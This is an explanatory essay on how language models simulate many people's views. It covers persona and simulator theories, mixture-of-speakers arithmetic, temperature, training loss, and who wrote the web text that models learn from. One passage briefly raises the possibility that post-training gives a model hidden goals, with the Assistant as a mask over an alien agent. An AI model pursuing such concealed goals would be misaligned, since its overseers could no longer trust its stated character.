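# Can one AI speak for many people? Simulated viewpoints and averages of web text

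## What it means for one AI to give many people's views

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can answer a question in its usual voice or as somebody else would. Suppose a user asks what it thinks of a proposal to raise the minimum wage, and it writes a few careful paragraphs with points on each side. She then asks what a union organiser and a small employer would say, and it writes two different speeches. The organiser's is about rents and staff who quit after a month, and the employer's is about thin margins and who will cover Saturdays. The same program wrote all of these answers, and no organiser or employer took part.

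People casually ask an AI for other people's views to think a problem through, and researchers do so on a large scale. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes two common uses. Simulated respondents answer surveys in place of people, and developers train and test chatbots on simulated users. How much to trust these answers depends partly on how the program produces them, and explaining that requires a few terms.

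The program is a language model. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a piece and adding it to the text so far. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) represents the model as a probability distribution $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next piece. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers then use examples and rewards to turn that text predictor into an assistant.

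*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue an argument on a web forum, a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, dispositions and writing styles. A persona is a character, real or invented, whose way of speaking and thinking the model reproduces. The helpful character that answers when the user asks for no other is also a persona. Marks and colleagues call it the Assistant, capitalised to distinguish it from the software product as a whole. The system puts the user's words into a transcript of a conversation between a user and an Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's next lines. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a named or described person, or to say what that person would say. So the Assistant answered "What do you think?", and the question about the organiser and the employer was a persona prompt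 for two other characters.

### Karpathy's advice

In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, recommended thinking of language models as simulators rather than entities. He advised against asking a model "What do you think?" because "There is no 'you'": the model has not thought about the topic for a while and formed an opinion in the way a person does. He recommended persona prompts instead, in which the user asks who would make a good group to explore the topic and then what they would say. A model asked for its own view still answers, but with a personality "implied by the statistics of its finetuning data", that is, by post-training. Karpathy thinks asking this way is fine, though he finds the result less mysterious than people suppose.

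In the wage example, the user picked the organiser and the employer herself. Karpathy would let the model pick the panel as well, so anyone it leaves out, such as a teenager looking for a first job, stays out unless the user notices. He doesn't claim that the panel's answers would match those of real people, and he reports no test. Kang and colleagues argue that prompting a post-trained assistant to play personas gives inaccurate and stereotyped predictions, and that a model fresh from pre-training does better. Their objection is serious, but their experiments don't settle how well ChatGPT or Claude would play the union organiser. The experiments had models continue the human side of conversations, such as Reddit threads and chats with AI systems, which is quite different from arguing about wages. They also used open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),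 which are small compared with the assistants most people use.

### Where the simulator idea comes from

Karpathy was summarizing an idea that others had developed from 2022 onwards. *Simulators* (2022), a long essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, popularized the word "simulator". The blog Astral Codex Ten dates the essay to September of that year, just before ChatGPT. The essay distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes that appear when the model runs. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but when the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, since another student can pass under the same laws. janus argued that people make the corresponding mistake when they take one answer from GPT-3, then OpenAI's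 best-known model, for GPT-3's own belief or the limit of what it can do, since a different prompt would have started a different character.

janus also rejected a tempting halfway view, on which the model is an agent that cares only about playing roles. An agent that cared about predicting text correctly would want easier text to predict, and would steer towards it when it could. Pre-training gives no incentive for that. The model only predicts text that already exists, and nobody runs its output forward during training and scores the consequences. What remains is role play with no player behind it.

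Jacob Andreas (2022) made a narrower claim that December in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that current models, while predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then shape what the models write next. In one of his examples, a bowling ball and a leaf fall together in a vacuum chamber while Pat looks on. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, GPT-3 had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then added that Pat was wrong. GPT-3's text separated what is true from what a given person would believe, and the user wants the same separation for her organiser and her employer. A couple of samples are weak evidence, and Andreas does not overstate them.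 His paper opens with a GPT-3 passage that contradicts itself, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died but also ate it throughout childhood.

Shanahan and colleagues explained the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a language model answers without picking an object, keeping each answer consistent with the earlier ones. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They think characters work in the same way. Many remain possible, and each line of the conversation rules some out. The simulated union organiser therefore has no settled opinion about, say, a lower rate for under-18s until the user raises it, and a second run may produce an organiser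 who disagrees with the first.

Kang and colleagues do not count such a disagreement as a model error. A short list of traits fits many people, so two runs may produce two different people, and an experimenter who wants one consistent person has to add each new trait to the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the problem with the object is easy to fix, for example by having the model record its choice in text that the player cannot see. Many current assistants do write hidden notes before they answer. But their larger conclusion does not depend on the game. They argue that with a pre-trained model "it is role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath the characters.

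### The persona selection model

There is a gap between these accounts and the assistant on the user's screen. janus was describing models that have only learned to predict, and Shanahan and colleagues say outright that they have the pre-trained model in mind. The user is typing to a post-trained one. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed a bridge in February 2026. Their persona selection model makes a claim in two parts:

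1. In pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and users of an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that persona.

They don't claim originality and credit Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues, among others. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant with Hamlet, whose psychology we can sensibly discuss even though he isn't real. If this comparison holds, "There is no 'you'" is not quite right, because "you" refers to a character that developers have deliberately shaped.

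Marks and colleagues do not know how complete the account is. Post-training might also give the model goals that belong to no persona. They lay out a range of positions, from the model as an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask to the model as a neutral engine in which only the characters have goals. One of their experiments illustrates the difficulty. They wrote a text in which the user, not the Assistant, flips a coin. Heads means a harmless sum about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that the Assistant prefers, while the pre-trained model it was built from typically stayed near even odds.

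Marks and colleagues do not think this decides between the positions. One explanation they offer is that the Assistant's traits show up in everything the model writes, perhaps in every persona. If so, a user who asks for a union organiser's view may get an organiser with some of the Assistant's traits. They are also unsure whether the account will stay accurate, because developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025 and more of it could make models less persona-like. By the end of that year they had not found the account a worse guide, though they offer this as an intuition, not a measurement.

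### A digest of the web, or a cultural technology

Other researchers think that talk of agents gives the program too much credit. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, writing with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, argued that language models lack the direct contact with the world that useful innovation needs. Her co-author Henry Farrell, a political scientist, sets out the position in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, a post on his blog, Programmable Mutter. On this view, any knowledge a model can reach rests on "static statistical compressions" of patterns in what people have produced. A child learns how things work by trying them, and a real organiser forms an opinion of a new wage bill by talking to members and watching what happens to their hours. The simulated organiser can only recombine what organisers, and people who write about them, have already put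 on record.

Andreas discusses a related objection from Emily Bender and colleagues, who argue that these models lack any intention to communicate, partly because their training text comes from authors who share no coherent viewpoint. He accepts much of this, since the web as a whole contradicts itself and a model of it will do the same from one sample to the next. But a single document is mostly consistent, and a model that predicts documents well has to represent what kind of author wrote each one, so a model of the web need not produce an average of it.

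Both camps accept that pre-training supplies only patterns in text. They disagree about situations that nobody has written about. janus holds that most prompts that yield coherent text never occurred in the training data, and that a good predictor still continues them sensibly because it has learned general rules. Gopnik expects models to be weak specifically in new situations.

Gopnik, Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans have since built a third view on the idea of a digest. In an article in *Science*, they classed language models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print and libraries. Farrell explains that culture is, among other things, a store of formulas, conventions, tropes and stereotypes, and that the models are powerful tools for summarising and recombining them. He compares the models with markets and bureaucracies, which also make usable but lossy summaries of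 things too complex for one person to grasp. He counts the role-play account as one version of the cultural view, so a person can hold both. On the cultural view, the user has consulted something closer to a library than to a pair of witnesses. That can be very useful, provided she remembers that the material summarised includes stereotypes.

### Four questions about a simulated view

The user can't tell from any of these theories whether her organiser and her employer are any good. "Good" can mean four different things here, and people arguing about simulated opinion often switch from one meaning to another.

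One test of a simulated viewpoint is whether the answer sounds like the person. Readers can judge this immediately from a general idea of how, for example, union organisers talk, and current assistants pass easily. This is the weakest test, because the reader's idea and the model's answer may draw on the same clichés.

Whether an answer predicts the person is a separate question, and testing it requires finding out what a particular organiser actually says. The wage prompt didn't name one. Suppose the user has in mind the woman who runs the union branch at the local hospital. She may support the rise but want apprentices excluded, for reasons that the label "union organiser" doesn't reveal. More generally, Kang and colleagues point out that any short description of traits massively underspecifies an individual.

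A model can be good at predicting individuals but bad at reproducing the spread of opinion across a population, or the reverse. Suppose 70 of every 100 small employers oppose the rise and 30 support it. A model that always writes an opponent is right about 70 employers in 100, but it makes the trade look unanimous. A second model that assigns 70 noes and 30 yeses at random gets the spread exactly right, but on average it matches only 58 employers in 100 ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$). Someone reading the speeches one at a time would notice neither fault. Kang and colleagues similarly warn that a model simulating users may look reasonable in any single case but still represent a population poorly if it keeps producing much the same reply.

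A further question is whether any of these simulated views is a standpoint, meaning a view that someone holds from a social position and a life, and can answer for. The hospital organiser's members can ask her why she wanted the apprentices left out, and they can vote her out of office. Even a simulation that predicted her every word could do so without anyone on the user's screen holding the view. Andreas sees no reason to expect a model trained on people who disagree to believe, as a whole, anything about a given proposition, and attributes beliefs instead to the agents it models in a particular context. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to speak of a persona's beliefs and values, as one does with a character in a story, but neither these personas nor Andreas's agents would have to live with the wage.

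## How a language model stores many speakers, and when its answer is an average

Web text seldom comes with a note of what its writer believed. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats those beliefs as a hidden variable, absent from the training data. In its example, the same short text might come from a Viking hero or from a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. A model that has to continue such a text predicts best if it allows for both. The mixture account turns this into a formula:

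$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{speakers}} p(\text{speaker} \mid \text{context}) \times p(\text{text} \mid \text{speaker}, \text{context})$$

The context is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. A "speaker" is a kind of writer, which can be one person, such as Barack Obama, or a broad group, such as people who complain about parking. For each speaker, the first factor is a weight, the probability that this speaker is the writer. The second is the probability that this speaker would write this text.

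We can split up any prediction in this way, so the formula by itself has almost no content. It becomes a claim about language models if we add that the weights start near each speaker's share of the training text and shift by the right amount as evidence about the speaker comes in. That claim is an idealisation, and the evidence for it is decent but partial.

### Two camps and a tax

Suppose that everything on the web about a proposed carbon tax comes from two camps. Camp A wrote 60% of the text and wants a tax of 10 dollars a tonne. Camp B wrote 40% and wants 50. Every writer names the camp's figure and no other. A user types "The right tax, in dollars a tonne, is", which gives no hint of a camp, so the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4:

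$$p(10) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6 \qquad p(50) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$$

The arithmetic mean of the positions is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 50 = 26$, which nobody holds. The model won't write 26 either, because it chooses among pieces of text and doesn't average the numbers they stand for. It writes 10 or 50, and no camp is fixed until it does. If it writes 50, that figure becomes part of the context. Only camp B ever uses 50, so B's weight rises to 1 and the model goes on to give B's reasons. A hundred fresh runs would produce about sixty arguments for 10 and forty for 50.

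Now suppose the user puts a phrase before the question, say "for our grandchildren's sake", which is four times as likely to appear in B's text as in A's. The update multiplies each camp's weight by the relative likelihood of the phrase, so A stays at $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ and B rises to $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Dividing by the total of 2.2 gives B about 73% and A about 27%. Most answers will now be 50, even though the user has mentioned no camp or figure. On this account, a persona prompt works the same way but provides much stronger evidence.

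Andreas recounts a test by Lin and colleagues on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. When the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the share fell below 20%. The prompts changed only what sort of person seemed to be answering, and gave no facts about the questions.

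Each camp's starting weight is its share of the text, not its share of the people. As long as the shares of text stayed the same, the arithmetic would not change if camp B were a few hundred prolific bloggers and camp A were half the country.

### How closely real models follow the formula

Developers once built mixtures of this kind explicitly. *Contextual Language Model Adaptation for Conversational Agents* (2018) describes a speech-recognition system whose developers split the training text by a dimension such as topic or speaking style, built a separate model from each part, and took a weighted average of the models' predictions. A current language model is a single network with no separate part for each speaker, and nobody programs the averaging into it. Researchers therefore have to test whether it behaves as if it were averaging speakers.

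Andreas tried this with a toy encyclopedia. He generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each, from three types of author in equal proportions. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, contradictions included. Nothing in the text identified the author. He then trained a small network on the documents and sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth piece of a document recovered the author type 98% of the time. The output as a whole was as contradictory as the encyclopedia, but the network hadn't averaged its authors into one.

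Checking the mixture weights requires a case where the correct ones can be calculated. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) used loaded dice, among other sources, in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on unlabelled sequences of rolls, each from one of three dice. Anyone who knows how the dice are loaded can calculate, after each roll, the probability that each die produced the sequence. The network's middle layers held a direction for each die and mixed these directions in proportions close to the calculated probabilities. When the researchers changed those proportions, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice, so the network was using the proportions to make its predictions.

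Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta, statements by one of three personas and read the weight on each persona from the model's internal state. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. They treat this as qualitative evidence, because nobody can compute the ideal weights for comparison.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used a version of the mixture formula to predict how a model's answers change as its prompt fills up with examples of a persona, such as a narcissist's replies to yes-or-no questions. On held-out data, their predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The fit depends on evidence adding up more slowly than it ideally would. In the tax example, four independent phrases,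 each four times as likely from camp B, should multiply B's odds by $4^4 = 256$. The paper instead lets the strength of $N$ examples grow as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so that later examples count for less. If $\alpha$ were one half, the four phrases would count as two and multiply the odds by only 16.

A third pattern also fits, though *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) calls this reading speculative. When a model is given an ordinary prompt followed by text in some other character's voice, it assigns the opening words a very low probability. Over the next several dozen tokens (words or parts of words), its predictions approach those it makes when the prompt names the character, as they would if weight were moving from one speaker to another.

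Yan and colleagues also found a case where the account fails. They hid strings of brackets in random text. The right next bracket in such a string can depend on much earlier ones. Their network kept track of the full bracket history, and no short list of weights summarized the context. They leave open which natural text behaves like the dice in this respect and which behaves like the brackets.

### Three meanings of "average"

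People who say that a language model gives "the average of the internet" may mean any of three things, and these give different results in the tax example.

| | Prompt with no hint of a camp | Prompt with the phrase that favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean position | 26 | about 39 |
| Commonest position | 10 | 50 |
| A draw from the mixture | 10 (60% of the time) or 50 (40%) | 10 (27%) or 50 (73%) |

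The mean is furthest from what a language model does. A different kind of program, one that outputs a single number and is penalized by the square of its distance from each writer's figure, would settle on 26. A language model might write 26 if the user asked for the mean, or if some writers argued for a compromise at that level, but those writers would then be a third camp. Many disagreements have no mean. For example, several policies lie between banning a drug and selling it in supermarkets, but none is the arithmetic middle.

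Drawing from the mixture can also mislead. A user who asks once and gets 50 sees a fluent argument for 50, with no sign that most of the text supports the other answer. She would have to ask many times, in fresh conversations, to see the split.

### Temperature

Whether she gets a draw or the commonest position depends largely on temperature, the setting that decides how strongly the model favours its most probable wording over less probable ones. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

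$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the split stays at 60 to 40. At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. At $T = 0.1$ the split is about 98 to 2, and near zero the model gives the majority view every time. Temperatures above 1 make the split more even, about 55 to 45 at $T = 2$.

Camp B still has a weight of 0.4 in the model at a temperature near zero, and the phrase about grandchildren would change every answer to 50. But someone who sees only the answers to the plain prompt can't tell a 60/40 split from a 99/1 split. If the answers all look alike, the model may have lost the minority view in training, or whoever set the temperature may have hidden it.

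Temperature acts on pieces of text, not on opinions, so at a temperature near zero the model is certain to give the majority view only if its supporters all word it the same way. Suppose camp A, with 60% of the speakers, writes its figure as "10", "ten" and "$10" equally often, while camp B always writes "50". Each of A's wordings then has a probability of 20%, against 40% for B's, and at a temperature near zero the model always writes "50", the minority position.

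Favouring the most common answer can be what a user wants. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models on records of online chess games. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a good move tends to be more common than any single blunder. Zhang and colleagues proved that without the lower temperature, a model that exactly reproduces an equal mixture of players can't beat the best of them. Even with it, a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because their moves were less varied.

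Lowering the temperature works in chess because the blunders it removes are errors. On a policy question it removes an opinion, since camp B's figure isn't a mistaken version of camp A's. The procedure doesn't distinguish opinions from blunders.

### What the pre-training loss rewards

*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), a paper on simulated survey respondents, argues that loss functions like cross-entropy erase differences within groups because they reward more likely text. The tax example is small enough that we can use it to check whether this conclusion follows.

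Cross-entropy is the score that pre-training tries to lower. For each piece of text, take the probability that the model had given to the piece that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the model gives 10 a probability of $q$ and 50 the rest, its average loss on the two camps' text is

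$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1 - q)$$

The curve reaches its minimum loss of 0.673 where its slope is zero, at $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.6$. A model that gives 10 a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.984. As $q$ approaches 1, the loss grows to infinity because 40% of the documents have 50 instead, so always predicting the majority answer is about the worst a model can do by this measure.

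For any true distribution $p$, the average loss equals the entropy of $p$, which is fixed, plus a gap that is zero only when the model's distribution equals $p$. Zhang and colleagues rely on this result, which implies that with unlimited data and no restriction on the function being fitted, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the mixture of its sources exactly. The result holds separately for each context, so where the text reveals which group a writer belongs to, the best prediction is that group's own spread of opinion. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't by itself require the model to flatten differences of opinion.

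Training also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the views of small groups. Suppose one group writes 1% of the text about the tax, and 90% of its text favours 50. A model that doesn't distinguish the group, and predicts the general 60/40 split for its members, adds about 0.55 to the loss on each of their documents. Averaged over all the text, this adds 0.0055, on a total of 0.673. Training therefore pushes the model only weakly to learn the difference, and with limited data and computing power it may learn many other things first.

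Yan and colleagues saw a related effect in their dice and other artificial data. They gave three main sources 90% of the training sequences and split the rest among a growing number of minor sources. As each minor source's share shrank, the networks relied less on recognising memorised sources and more on general rules applied to the current sequence. The shift disappeared when the researchers kept the amount of data per minor source fixed, whereas a wider network only delayed it. If people resemble dice in this respect, which is a big assumption, a speaker who has left little text may get no component of her own, and the model will have to infer what she is like from the prompt.

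Imperfect models also produce text that no speaker would write. Andreas calls a language model a smoothed version of the distribution it learned from, and smoothing could give even 26 a small probability. A model can also mix speakers. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its preliminary notes, began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, and then called it correct and apologised. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two incompatible pictures of the Assistant, one in which it answers no to simple yes-or-no sums and one in which it is knowledgeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a post-trained model, and reward training can shift the weights in ways the cross-entropy argument doesn't cover.

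### The limit set by a description

When a prompt names Barack Obama, a model gives most of the weight to him as the speaker, and its predictions were shaped by the many words he has published. It would still have to extrapolate his view of a tax he never discussed.

Ann, a 45-year-old nurse who rents an apartment in Toronto, has published nothing. The user can only describe her, and the model can only spread its weights over the kinds of writer who fit:

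$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{description}) = \sum_{\text{speakers}} p(\text{speaker} \mid \text{description}) \times p(\text{text} \mid \text{speaker}, \text{description})$$

Ann doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Her colleague Beth is also a 45-year-old nurse who rents in Toronto, so the user's description of her is identical, and so is the prediction. Suppose that people who fit the description split 60/40 between 10 and 50, that Ann wants 10, and that Beth wants 50. The model gives each of them a 60% chance of saying 10. If the user draws one answer for each woman, the chance of getting both right is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The chance of getting both wrong, with Ann saying 50 and Beth saying 10, is also $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. The simulation matches the split among such nurses, but it doesn't show which nurse holds which view.

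A more capable model wouldn't fix this. It might know more about nurses in Toronto and get the split more nearly right, but it would still make the same prediction for Ann and Beth. Only information that separates the two women can help, and the best source is what they themselves have said. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) treats a new user as one of a stock of AI-generated personas, or a mixture of them, and updates the weights on those personas with each answer the user gives. If Beth answers an earlier question in a way that is four times as likely from people who want 50 as from the others, her chance of wanting 50 rises from 40% to 73%, by the same calculation as before, while Ann's stays at 40%. The method assumes that the stock contains a persona sufficiently like Beth, and how well any such approach predicts real individuals has to be measured.

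A longer description doesn't necessarily carry more information about the person. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), the model expanded a bare demographic template into a detailed persona. When it was prompted to write the persona as a narrative, the group's overall results came closer to human data. But the model had invented the added details. Giving one simulated nurse a sick father and another a love of hill-walking may well make a group of simulated nurses more like a real group, but it doesn't add any information about Ann.

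## Whose words are in the web text

On the real web, as in the carbon tax example, a group's weight depends on how much it has written, not on how many people belong to it. Many people have published nothing. *Large language models that replace human participants*, by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, cites a 2021 estimate that 37% of the world's population had never been online.

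The people who wrote the rest are hard to count, because web pages seldom carry reliable information about who wrote them. Sites and pages are easier to count. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages that many developers use for training. They ranked domains by how many well-connected domains link to them. In August 2026 the top 1% of domains held about 29% of the pages. This share is only a rough guide to how few people wrote the pages, since some of these domains are platforms with a great many authors, while others belong to a single newspaper or university.

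In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page. Three-quarters belonged to organisations. The individuals most often worked in the arts, design and media, for example as photographers or writers. A model simulating a small employer has plenty of company text to draw on, but companies presumably wrote most of it to sell things, not to discuss the minimum wage.

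Estimates of the mix of languages on the web vary a lot. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at only about 20% of web pages and Chinese at about 19%. W3Techs counts sites, while OBDILCI counts pages and relies partly on estimates. For training, the mix in the archive matters most. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 36% of Common Crawl's pages are only in English and another 25% combine English with another language. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented, and in December 2024 it started a project to recruit speakers of other languages.

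English text also comes from some countries far more than others. Lucy and colleagues could find a location for 63% of their websites. Most of those were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and India came third.

### What the filters remove

Before training, developers filter the archive to remove pages in the wrong language and pages that look like poor text. One kind of quality filter is a small program trained to tell a reference collection from ordinary web pages. GPT-3's filter used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to as its examples of good text.

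Lucy and colleagues rebuilt ten filters, ran them on a random page from each website, and compared the results with what the owner's "about" page said. When the GPT-3 filter removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, it removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of pages by realtors. When it kept only the top 10%, it kept 38% of pages by news correspondents and 37% of pages by game developers. Across the quality filters that score pages with a trained model, people in less prestigious occupations lost slightly more of their pages.

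Language filters removed pages from some regions more often than others, even though every site in the study had already passed one test for English. One common filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages listed products, and some mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained names that the filter classified as non-English.

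Lucy and colleagues had predicted that the filters would prefer the polished text of organisations, but the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth, though a critic might have expected one. They tested each filter separately, whereas developers combine several, and companies publish too little about their current filters for anyone to work out the total effect. The direction of the effect is still clear enough for home inspectors. If a user asks a model for inspectors' views on a new building code, journalists who wrote about inspectors probably make up a larger share of the text it learned from than of the original web.

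### Text that a machine wrote

A growing share of web text comes from language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

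Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate is three times as high, even though both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, an open model called Open Pangram. The Pew figure is the raw share of pages flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for errors. They estimate that Open Pangram catches about 72% of English text that is entirely AI-written. Correcting the Pew figure with that rate and 1% false alarms raises it to about 13%, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

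The detector's settings probably explain some of the remaining difference. Pew Research Center reports that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag is a mistake. In the other study, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period. So Pew used a stricter setting, which will have missed more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text. The estimate of a tenth is best read as low, and the estimate of a third depends heavily on modelling.

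New pages contain much more AI text than old ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled websites published between 2022 and 2025 from the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were at least partly AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The researchers tested six common fears about the effects and found support for only two, that the range of meaning narrows and that the tone becomes more positive.

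AI text is also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 12% of pages in the most central group of domains and 27.5% in the least central. The two least central groups, which include a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon, account for about four-fifths of the growth since the end of 2021. People who are not journalists or officials are most likely to write about their work on sites like these. If the hairdresser has an AI assistant write her page, a later model learns less about how hairdressers write and more about how assistants do. It may still learn what she thinks, because these percentages include pages that a person wrote and an AI only edited.

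### The missing label

Even on a perfectly balanced web, text would seldom state who wrote it. A model would therefore have to learn what a group thinks largely from text that names the group, and outsiders may have written much of that text.

Suppose blind people wrote 1,000 pages about immigration but mentioned their sight on only 20 of them, because it was rarely relevant. Suppose sighted people wrote another 80 pages that mention both immigration and blind people, such as news reports and charity appeals. A prompt that asks for a blind person's view of immigration shares its key words with 100 pages, and sighted people wrote 80 of those. The other 980 pages by blind people contain most of their opinions on immigration, but nothing on those pages shows that the writers are blind.

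Wang and colleagues use the term "misportrayal" for the expected result, in which the model describes a group as outsiders do rather than as its members describe themselves. Their argument makes this likely but not certain. A model can distinguish "I am blind" from "blind people are", and a good predictor will give more weight to first-person text when prompted for it. However, a sighted novelist also writes "I am blind", and a blind person who mentions her blindness may be writing mostly about that. Researchers have to measure how well a model separates these cases.

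### Insiders, outsiders and four models

To measure it, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They chose 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or a combination of race and gender. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves, and 100 people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. In July and August 2023, they put the same questions to four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. They prompted each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, "a person with impaired vision" living in America, and collected 100 answers per identity and question from each.

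People and models answered in their own words. Each model's answers were compared with both sets of human answers on six measures: two of wording, two of meaning, and two ratings on a five-point scale, such as how liberal an answer was. With four models, this gives 24 comparisons for each identity on a single question.

Three identities stood out on the question of what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. Each identity also had two political questions, chosen because opinion varied along that dimension, which gave 48 comparisons per identity. On these questions, the model was closer to the outsiders in 32 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation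 Z, and 26 for a woman, but only 15 for a White person.

For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person could say this, but it is exactly what a sighted person might invent when asked to imagine a blind person's politics.

The result for White people looks odd, since they are well represented among people who write on the web. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so text that does mention it often comes from others. Outsiders also often write about non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but for different reasons. This explanation fits the missing-label argument well, although it was offered after the results were known. A direct test would measure how much of the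 text naming each group was written by its members.

The effect disappeared on annotation tasks. The researchers had people, and models simulating them, judge whether short messages were offensive and rewrite gloomy messages to be more positive. They compared the first set of answers by race and the second by gender. Insiders and outsiders answered much alike in both tasks, so a model could hardly resemble outsiders more than insiders.

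### How strong the result is

The 24 comparisons are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be, because the six measures all score the same answers and one unusual set can move several of them at once. The human groups also often differed little. In many cases Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between insiders' answers and outsiders' imitations, though the difference was clearer for identities such as Black women. A model can therefore be reliably closer to the outsiders, but by a small margin.

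Some of the human answers may also have been written by AI. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers and marked those that an AI seemed to have written. These made up 8 in 100 answers from people imitating a woman and none from women themselves. For non-binary people the figures were 6 and 2. The researchers could not find a reliable way to filter out such answers, so they left them in. Two of the six measures match each model answer to the nearest human answer, so a few AI-written answers among the imitators could make the model seem closer to that group. This can't explain everything, since two other sets showed the opposite pattern, and nobody checked the sets for impaired vision. But a repeat of the study would need to rule it out.

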